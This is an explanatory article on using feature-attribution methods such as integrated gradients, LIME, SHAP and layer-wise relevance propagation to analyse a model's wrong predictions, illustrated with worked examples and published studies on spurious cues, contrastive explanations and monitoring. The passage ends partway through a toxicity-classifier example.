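# Error analysis with feature attribution: what it reveals, how far methods agree, and whether to fix the data or the model

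## What is feature attribution, and why apply it to a model's mistakes?

Feature attribution is a group of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method scores each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence, a region of a photograph, or a column in a table of patient records, by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017, mostly for image and text classifiers. Engineers can also apply these methods to wrong outputs as part of error analysis, the part of model development in which people study where a model fails and try to work out why.

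Error analysis normally begins with counting errors. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cars and boats, and an engineer tests it on 500 of each. Its accuracy, the share of photographs it labels correctly, is 92%, which leaves 80 errors. A confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted classes, shows that 20 of the errors are cars labelled "boat" and 60 are boats labelled "car". The engineer then splits the test set into subgroups and finds that the classifier mislabels 45 of the 50 photographs that show a boat on a trailer beside a road. Its error rate is 90% on this subgroup and less than 4% on the other photographs.

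That discovery is useful, but the engineer still does not know what went wrong, because error counts show which inputs a model fails on, not which features of those inputs it used. The model may treat asphalt as evidence for a car, or it may respond to the trailer's wheels or the absence of water. Each of these explanations would produce the same counts but send the engineer looking for different training photographs. The engineer also found the subgroup only because somebody thought of trailers and marked them in the test set.

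The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the difference between the "what" of a problem (the relation between inputs and labels) and the "how" (the cues a model uses to make its predictions). Ordinary training and testing deal only with the "what". If a wrong cue correlates strongly enough with the label, nothing in training stops a model from relying on it, and its accuracy can still be high.

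### Right for the wrong reason

In an example that people still cite, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier on a public collection of internet newsgroup posts to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It labelled 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, but attributions for individual predictions gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers ran the classifier on ordinary web pages, half about each subject, its accuracy was 57.3%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

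"Posting" is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. It comes from a dataset artefact, a regularity left by how the data was collected or labelled that a model can exploit. Spurious cues can also arise without an artefact. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a highway in the background of car photographs. Cars are often on roads, so even a carefully collected set of photographs would probably contain this correlation.

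A model that depends on a spurious cue can fail when the cue is missing, as "Posting" was from the web pages, or when it is present but misleading, like the road beside the boat on its trailer. Held-out accuracy tends not to reflect either kind of failure, because developers usually draw the held-out examples from the same collection as the training examples, and the cue works equally well in both sets.

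This is also why mistakes are worth examining. In a photograph of a car on a road, the car and the road both support the label "car", so an engineer may dismiss a high score on the road. In a photograph of a boat beside a road, only the road supports that label. If the model answers "car" and the road gets the high score, the engineer has a possible explanation for the error, and perhaps for some of the model's correct answers too.

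### What the scores measure

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a definition that fits most of the methods. Let $F$ be the function the model computes, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ the input, and $x'$ a second input for comparison. An attribution is a list of numbers $(\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d)$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to $x'$. A positive number means the feature raised $F$, and a negative number means it lowered $F$. The analyst has to choose $F$ and $x'$ before computing anything.

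$F(x)$ is the target output, the number being explained. A classifier produces a score for every class, so the analyst has to choose which number to explain. An error leaves more options than a correct prediction because the predicted class and the true class differ. The analyst can explain the score of the predicted class, the score of the true class, the difference between them, or the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

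Feature attribution can also be applied to either a class's raw score or its probability. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that converts raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) adds a numerical reason, using a model that sums two features and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out as it approaches 1. With one feature at 100 and the other at 0, the active feature receives a contribution of 0.5. With both at 100, each receives 0.25, so a feature appears to matter half as much because a second feature supports the same answer. If attribution is applied to the sum before the sigmoid, the first feature contributes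 100 in both cases.

The comparison input $x'$ is the baseline, meaning the reference input or way of removing a feature against which the method measures a contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by the way people assign blame. When we call something the cause of an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For a photograph they suggest an all-black image, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. None of these is obviously the right way to represent "the photograph without the road", and the choice can change the scores a good deal.

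### The main families of methods

A made-up model with two features helps compare the formulas. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether a product review contains the words "not" and "good" (1 for present, 0 for absent), and let the score for "negative review" be $F(x) = x_1 x_2$, which is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. The review being explained contains both words, and the baseline review contains neither.

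**Gradients.** The oldest of these methods for deep networks uses the derivative of the target output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A feature gets a high score if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from linear models, in which the weight on a pixel shows its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues called the resulting picture a saliency map.

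Multiplying by the feature's own value gives input-times-gradient:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. In the review example, both derivatives are 1, so each word scores 1 under either formula. The input-times-gradient scores add up to 2, but the output they are meant to explain is 1.

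Gradients have a worse problem, which is that they can give a score of zero to a feature responsible for the model's whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model that has one feature, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which neural networks contain many of, pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is therefore zero, and so is the feature's score.

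**Integrated gradients.** The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Intuitively, the method fades the input in gradually and credits each feature with the change it causes along the way. In the flat example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its integral is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

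Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the review example, each word gets 1/2. But because each score includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With an all-black baseline, for example, a black tyre gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it.

**Occlusion.** A more direct approach is to cover part of the input and run the model again:

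$$\phi_p = F(x) - F(x \text{ with part } p \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion scores each part of the input by how much the output drops when that part is removed. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at each position, the probability of the correct class and the network's top-ranked label. Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, but because it removes one part at a time, it is poorly suited to features that work together. Removing either word from the review lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word receives the full credit of 1.

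**LIME.** Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many parts at once, at random. The program first divides the input into units that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then generates thousands of versions with some units missing, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

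$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which units it kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for altered inputs closer to the original, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the number of units in the explanation small. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. LIME approximates a complicated model with a linear one that should hold near one input.

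The approximation can differ from the model's output. If the four possible versions of the review have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best fit has a coefficient of 1/2 for each word and a constant of −1/4. It therefore gives 3/4 for the full review, while the model's output is 1.

**SHAP.** Shapley additive explanations borrow from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Features take the place of players:

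$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the expected target output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one by one. In the review, whichever word is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

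Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among additive feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores and a constant, the output with no features known, sum to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the input scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of features, its score does not fall.

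Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it covers every subset of the features, and twenty features have about a million subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly twenty features, and most programs approximate the values instead. Kernel SHAP, for instance, uses LIME's regression with a different weighting, which Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

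**Modified back-propagation.** Back-propagation computes gradients by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Several methods also work backwards but change the rule for passing a score through each unit. Intuitively, they treat the output as a quantity to pass back through the network until it reaches the input.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, makes the smallest change. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) sets out the rule, the signal $R$ passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's value was positive on the forward pass and the signal itself is positive:

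$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0] \cdot R_{\text{above}}$$

where $a$ is the unit's forward value. The pictures are sharper than plain gradients, but they omit negative evidence.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, shares out each unit's score in proportion to what the units below fed into it:

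$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the layer above. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

DeepLIFT, in the version of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network on a baseline as well and works with the differences between the two runs. At each unit it uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input where back-propagation would use the derivative, and the final scores satisfy

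$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This gives the feature its full score of 1 on the flat function above, because the output changed between the baseline and the input even though the slope at the input is zero.

Two other kinds of score are common. *Grad-CAM* (2016) computes gradients only as far back as the last convolutional layer of an image network, which still retains information about position, and produces a coarse map of important regions. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, some analysts use the attention weights as scores, since these govern how much each token draws on the others. Sarpong and Commey report a standing objection that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

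Current work still relies on these formulas. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) proposes a new method for tabular data and compares it with input-times-gradient, integrated gradients with 50 steps, SHAP with 200 background samples and LIME with 1,000 altered inputs, always with the predicted class as the target output. It then takes absolute values and rescales the scores to sum to one. This makes methods easier to compare, but anyone studying an error would want to keep the signs, which show whether a feature favoured the wrong label or counted against it. For language models, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) points to Captum, a toolkit that makes gradient-based attribution accessible for transformers, and notes that SHAP requires a lot of computation on long texts.

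### Whether to believe the scores

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. An unfaithful attribution can still look reasonable to a person. For example, most people would hope to see a heat map that highlights the hull of a boat, but that map would be wrong if the model had responded to the water. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They therefore use a weaker standard called local fidelity, which requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input.

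Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could separate errors in the model from errors in the attribution method. An engineer looking at the boat on its trailer has the same difficulty. A high score on the road may mean that the model treated the road as evidence of a car, or that the method put the score in the wrong place. Mistakes make the problem harder because an odd-looking explanation is easy to accept when the prediction is known to be wrong.

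How much attributions help with a list of errors therefore depends on three questions. What do they reveal about errors that accuracy and subgroup counts hide? Do different methods agree about the same error, and does agreement mean they are right? When a suspicious cue turns up, should the engineer change the data or the model, given that the fault may lie in either, or only in the input the model received?

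## How is a wrong prediction explained, step by step?

Feature attribution can explain one wrong prediction in seconds. Finding out why a model keeps making the same kind of mistake takes longer, because it depends on choices that the analyst makes before and after computing any scores. The procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Collect a sample of errors, together with comparable inputs that the model got right.
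2. Choose the target output.
3. Choose the baseline.
4. Compute the attributions.
5. Group the results to find patterns that recur.
6. State a hypothesis about the cue behind a pattern, in a form that somebody can test.

### Collecting errors and comparisons

An engineer needs comparisons to interpret the heat map of a single error. Suppose the road gets the highest score in most of the 45 mislabelled photographs of boats on trailers. This may not explain the errors, because the road may score just as highly in photographs that the model labels correctly. The closest comparisons are the five boats on trailers that the model got right. Boats on water show what the model normally uses to recognise a boat, and cars on roads show whether it generally treats asphalt as evidence for "car".

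The errors examined should be a random sample of the group under study. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) notes that inspecting heat maps one at a time is so tedious that analysts often rely on a few cherry-picked examples.

Another kind of comparison keeps the input fixed and changes the model. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took prompts on which a small language model had broken an instruction, and computed attributions on the same text for two larger models from the same family. Where a larger model corrected the error, the scores moved towards the right answer in every part of the prompt. Some of this shift follows from arithmetic, because the scores break down the model's preference for the wrong answer, and that preference had reversed in these cases. A more informative result is that the words stating the instruction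 counted against the error overall in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

### Choosing the number to explain

For a correct prediction, the natural target output is the score of the predicted class. For an error, this choice can hide the cause. Suppose a classifier sorts pathology reports into "malignant" and "benign", and labels a benign report "malignant". Two words contribute most to its scores:

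| Word | Added to "malignant" (predicted) | Added to "benign" (true) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cell" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "tumor" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Subtracting each word's score for the true class from its score for the predicted class shows which words favoured the wrong label. The difference is 1.3 for "tumor", which favoured the wrong label, and 0 for "cell", which raised both classes equally. Explaining either class alone ranks "cell" first, even though it did not cause the error. For the true class, "cell" scores 2.0 and "tumor" scores 0.2.

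The difference is also what decides the outcome. If $s$ is a class's raw score, the softmax gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{true}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{true}}}$$

so a word that adds the same amount to both scores leaves the ratio unchanged. Explaining the probability of the predicted class would also give "cell" zero in this example, but only because there are two classes. In a model with a hundred classes, a word that raises two of them equally takes probability away from the other ninety-eight. It would get credit for the predicted class even though it has no effect on the contest between the wrong answer and the right one.

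Researchers call this approach contrastive attribution, because it explains why the model gave one answer rather than another. Most methods need little change to support it. Integrated gradients, SHAP and input-times-gradient are all linear in the target output, so the analyst can compute scores for each answer separately and subtract. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies the idea to six methods and writes it as

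$$S^C = S^t - S^f$$

where $S^t$ holds the scores for the answer the model gave (the target) and $S^f$ the scores for the alternative (the foil).

When a method discards signs, the analyst has to subtract the two classes' derivatives before taking the magnitude. For example, if a feature has a derivative of 3 for the wrong class and −3 for the true class, subtracting the magnitudes gives 0, even though the derivative of the difference is 6.

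### Contrastive attribution in language models

The choice of target matters even more for a language model, which picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the scores for a single token mix several influences, such as grammar and meaning, and that tokens with equivalent meanings compete for probability.

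Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought the contrastive approach to language models. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to give the highest score to "from", the last word before the prediction. This is reasonable because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking". When Yin and Neubig explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did.

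They adapted three methods in this way. For occlusion, which they call erasure, the score of token $i$ becomes

$$\phi_i = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, $y_t$ is the target, $y_f$ is the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ set to zero. The score is high if erasing the token hurts the target more than it hurts the foil.

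Yin and Neubig tested the result on sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves". Contrastive scores generally ranked words like "teenagers" higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. This is evidence that contrastive scores find the words a linguist would expect, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 relied on those words.

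A second test bears directly on errors. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate words, and had to guess which one GPT-2 considered more likely. The model was wrong in half of the cases:

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was right | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Input-times-gradient | 78.3% | 49.8% |
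| Contrastive input-times-gradient | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Students did best on the errors when given contrastive explanations, but even then they did only slightly better than a coin toss. Choosing the right target makes an explanation of an error more relevant, but people may still be unable to anticipate the error from it.

#### Long answers

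When a language model writes a long answer, the analyst also has to decide where the answer went wrong. Tan and colleagues developed a procedure for this using 926 failures by small open-weight models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks with software tools. Four other language models each identified what they judged to be the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the tokens that at least two models chose. As the foil, the researchers used the highest-ranked alternative token that corrected the rest of the answer when substituted. They also required the wrong token's raw score to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so that the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

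These rules excluded most of the failures, mostly because no foil corrected the answer. The usable share was 41% in mathematics and between 17% and 21% in the other three tests. A single different token would have prevented each remaining error, so these errors are probably easier to explain than answers that go wrong gradually over several steps of reasoning.

In one of the usable cases, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style without any commas. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Tan and colleagues used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation built for transformers to explain why the model chose the comma over the word "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against a comma, but it hardly did. In a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, the word clearly counted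 against a comma.

Neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern on all four tests. For instruction-following, programming and tool use, a map of scores over the prompt was enough to show some pattern in most cases. But many errors in mathematics remained unexplained even after the researchers traced scores through the model's layers. This makes sense, because a model can miscalculate a power of 1.0175 without neglecting any word in the question.

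The explanation seems to depend only partly on the choice of foil. When the researchers tried three other foils on each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the top ten words stayed the same. But the sample is small, and the "barking" example shows that a different kind of foil can change the explanation completely.

### Explaining the loss

The target output can also be the loss. The scores then show which features made the prediction worse and which made it better, whichever class they favoured.

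Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a month. It flags a patient who does not return, which is a false positive. The raw score starts from a constant of −2.0, and three features change it:

$$-2.0 + 1.8 + 1.1 - 0.6 = 0.3$$

A raw score of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.574. Since the patient didn't return, the loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.574) = 0.854$. Now suppose that the 1.1 comes from a code for the admitting ward. Without it, the raw score would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 0.371. The ward code therefore accounts for 0.483 of the loss by occlusion. The same calculation for each feature, along with the Shapley values of the loss, gives:

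| Feature | Added to raw score | Loss without it | Effect on loss (occlusion) | Effect on loss (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | +1.8 | 0.201 | +0.653 | +0.575 |
| Ward code | +1.1 | 0.371 | +0.483 | +0.361 |
| Short stay | −0.6 | 1.241 | −0.387 | −0.208 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.727, which is the actual loss minus the loss from the constant alone (0.127). The occlusion effects add up to a different total, 0.749, because the loss is nonlinear and each removal starts from the same point.

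Attributing the loss adds little for this one patient, because it ranks the features in the same order as attributing the raw score does, but it is useful for comparing patients. If another patient with identical features did return to hospital, the ward code would again add 1.1 to the raw score, but removing it would raise the loss from 0.554 to 1.171. The code therefore increases the first patient's loss by 0.483 and reduces the second's by 0.617. Averaging these changes over many patients can show whether using the code makes the model better or worse, which attributions for the prediction cannot show. This requires a known outcome for every patient.

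### The hospital procedure-duration case

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known use of loss attribution. It introduced TreeExplainer, a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees. The researchers trained such a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, which helps with scheduling operating rooms. The data covered 147,000 procedures over four years, with 2,185 features for each. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if a hospital were using it. They then plotted how much individual features contributed to the squared error over time.

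They introduced one of the faults deliberately. To imitate a bug that a software change might cause, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms, 6 and 13, in the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the curve of the overall loss, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures. But in the plot for the room 6 feature, the feature's contribution to the loss jumped from negative (reducing the error) to positive (increasing it) when the swap began. Monitoring the inputs might also have missed the fault, because if surgeons use two rooms equally often, swapping the labels doesn't change how often each one appears.

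The other two problems were real, and nobody had noticed them when cleaning the data. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the general anaesthesia feature's contribution to the loss spiked. Lundberg and colleagues traced this to a broken link between two parts of the record in one hospital's system. Staff completed the note on inducing anaesthesia, but the system no longer filled in the field for the type of anaesthesia.

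The third plot concerned the feature that marks atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure. This feature lowered the loss at first, became less useful over time, and was raising the loss by the end. The records were correct here, but the procedure had become quicker and the model still predicted the old durations. The hospital had started using a balloon catheter that freezes tissue, better sensors on the older heat-based catheters, and specialised staff who shortened the preparation.

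In all three cases the plots showed which feature to investigate, but finding the cause took knowledge of the hospital. The room 6 test also favoured the method because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 features to look at. Someone watching all those curves would see some jump by chance.

### Choosing the baseline and computing the scores

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, distinguish a single fixed baseline from one drawn from the data. For the hospital model, Lundberg and colleagues used a baseline of 200 procedures drawn from the data.

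An analyst who draws the background from data must also choose which data to use. Suppose a linear model's score for "car" relative to "boat" rises by 2.0 times the share of the photograph that road covers, and road covers 0.6 of a boat photograph that the model mislabelled "car". A feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background data. If the background is the training set, where road covers 0.5 of the average photograph, road's SHAP value is 2.0 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the background is the boats that the model labelled correctly, where the average is 0.05, the value is 1.1. Both values are correct, but the first compares the photograph with a typical one, while the second compares it with successes on the same class, which is usually closer to what an engineer wants to know about an error.

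Computing the scores is the most routine step, but a few precautions are worthwhile. If the scores from integrated gradients or SHAP don't add up to the total the method guarantees, the approximation is too coarse. With methods that rely on random sampling, the analyst should run the program more than once to see how much the scores vary. For language models, Tan and colleagues found that the marker at the beginning of the text often receives a disproportionately large score, so they left out such special tokens before rescaling the remaining scores.

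### From single cases to patterns

An engineer with 45 heat maps can look at all of them. With thousands, some method of sorting is necessary.

**Clustering the maps.** *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early solution called spectral relevance analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The program computes a relevance map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps into a network and looks for groups with few links between them. The clustering also produces a sequence of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two neighbouring ones suggests clearly separate groups. A person then looks only at the few resulting groups.

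Clustering the maps groups pictures for which the model used the same region, whereas clustering the photographs themselves would group pictures that look alike.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 images. The horse images fell into four groups. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse images. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

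The researchers had already spotted the tag by looking at individual maps, so the stronger evidence that clustering is useful comes from a second model, a deep neural network. They had inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand and found nothing odd about aeroplanes, but clustering separated out a group of aeroplane images in which the network relied on the borders. The software had padded the photographs to make them square, as the network required, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky.

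The tag also shows a weakness of the technique, which split this one cue into two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. This is probably because the tag lands in a different place once the program has resized the map. A cue that moves freely, like a trailer, might not form a group at all. Tabular data doesn't have this problem because each column keeps its place, and SHAP values put all columns in the same units. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP values to group people in a mortality study who had a similar predicted risk for similar reasons.

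**Comparing the maps with human annotations.** If people have marked the part of each input that should matter, the analyst can measure how far the model's important features overlap with it. Let $S$ be the set of features that the attribution method picks out and $G$ the set that people marked. Boggust and colleagues define three measures:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

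Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overall similarity between the marked region and the region the model used. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the marked region that the model used, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the region the model used that lies inside the marked region. Suppose a photograph has 100 patches and the marked region, a boat, covers 20 of them. The attribution method picks out 10 patches, 2 of which are on the boat. IoU is then 2/28, or about 0.07, GTC is 2/20, or 0.1, and SC is 2/10, or 0.2. From these scores, the engineer knows without looking at the photograph that the model mostly used something other than the boat.

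The measures let an analyst sort thousands of cases. Boggust and colleagues describe eight recurring patterns, four of which concern wrong predictions:

| Pattern | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confuser | High IoU | A moped that the model called a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | High SC, low GTC | A shopping cart with two dogs in it, which the model called a whippet because of the dogs' faces |
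| Distractor | Low IoU | A moped in front of a church, which the model called a church |
| Context confusion | High GTC, low SC | A trailer truck beside a field, which the model called a harvester |

Several of these errors are debatable. A moped and a motor scooter are hard to tell apart, and the picture the model classified as a church does contain one.

The researchers tested the system with two users. A dermatologist spent 30 minutes examining a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 82%. By sorting the images by overlap, the dermatologist found many in which the model had relied on surrounding skin or on artefacts that occurred only in benign images, and concluded, "I would discard the model." The second user was a researcher who had previously studied a model of beer reviews by skimming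 a long unsorted file. In 45 minutes, this researcher found that the model relied on single words such as "beautiful" to predict ratings of a beer's appearance, and that some reviews had incomplete or incorrect annotations. Two users are too few to show how well the method works in general, but both found problems that affect whole groups of cases.

Low overlap between a model's attributions and human annotations doesn't prove that the model is using a spurious cue, because the annotations record where people expect the evidence to be. A dermatologist was interested rather than worried when the model used some skin just outside a lesion, since cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible pigment.

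### Monitoring without labels

Loss attribution and error samples both require the true answers, which in many applications arrive late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Attributions for the prediction don't require the true answer, so some engineers monitor those instead. Decker and colleagues note that Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms both offer this monitoring and treat a change in the attribution scores as a possible sign of declining performance.

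*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) develops the idea for tabular data. The thesis defines "explanation shift" as a statistical difference between the attributions for the training data and those for new data. One can measure such a difference by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart, as Mougan Navarro does to compare a model's treatment of social groups. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are indistinguishable. Monitoring attributions instead of inputs avoids alarms about changes in columns that the model ignores. Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than methods based on the data alone.

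However, a change in behaviour does not always mean more errors. Decker and colleagues object that it is unclear when a shift in attributions reliably signals worse performance. In the hospital case, for example, the attributions for the anaesthesia field would have changed when it went blank, because the input had changed. But when the heart procedure became quicker, the new patients could have looked exactly like the old ones in the data. The attributions would then have stayed the same, because the model and its inputs were the same, and the monitor would have shown no change while the errors grew.

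Decker and colleagues propose explaining an estimated change in performance instead. Their method first pairs new inputs with similar inputs from before the change, using optimal transport, a mathematical technique that makes the total difference between pairs as small as possible. It then restores the old values of different groups of features and uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature's shift contributed to the estimated change. If specks of dirt on a camera lens have made a model unreliable, for example, the scores should highlight the affected parts of the image. The method's weak point is the performance estimate, because without labels no method can estimate performance correctly for every kind of change. It therefore has to make an assumption about what has changed. The most convenient assumption is that only the inputs have changed, which the quicker heart procedure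 would violate.

### Forming a hypothesis

The final step is to turn a pattern into a claim about the model, which requires judgement, and careful people can disagree. Two annotators in Tan and colleagues' study independently sorted errors by whether the model had neglected relevant words, relied too much on irrelevant ones, or both. They agreed on only 39% of the instruction-following cases and 58% of the programming cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on programming errors rose to 83%. A team should therefore write down what counts as an instance of a pattern before counting.

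A good hypothesis specifies the cue, the direction of its effect and the inputs on which the effect should appear. An example is "Asphalt in the lower half of the picture raises the score for 'car' relative to 'boat', enough to change the label when the boat is out of the water." "The model looks at the background" is too vague to test. If a rival hypothesis is that the trailer's wheels are responsible, the engineer can compare the two with an intervention test, for instance by replacing the asphalt with grass and leaving the wheels in place.

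## What have attributions on errors revealed that overall scores hid?

Researchers have looked for suspicious cues in the errors of classifiers that sort comments, emails, medical scans and photographs, and more recently in wrong answers from generative models. They usually find some, but the evidence that these cues caused the errors varies widely in strength. In the weakest studies, it consists of attributions for a few chosen examples. Better evidence comes from measuring how the error rate changes with the cue, or from altering the cue to see whether the errors disappear.

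### Patterns in selected examples

An overall score can mislead before anyone computes an attribution. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a language model called RoBERTa to label readers' comments on news websites as toxic or non-toxic. They used 20,000 comments for training and 4,000 others for testing. The accuracy was 94%, which breaks down as follows:

| | Model answered "non-toxic" | Model answered "toxic" |
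|---|---|---|
| 3,684 non-toxic comments | 3,566 | 118 |
| 316 toxic comments | 120 | 196 |

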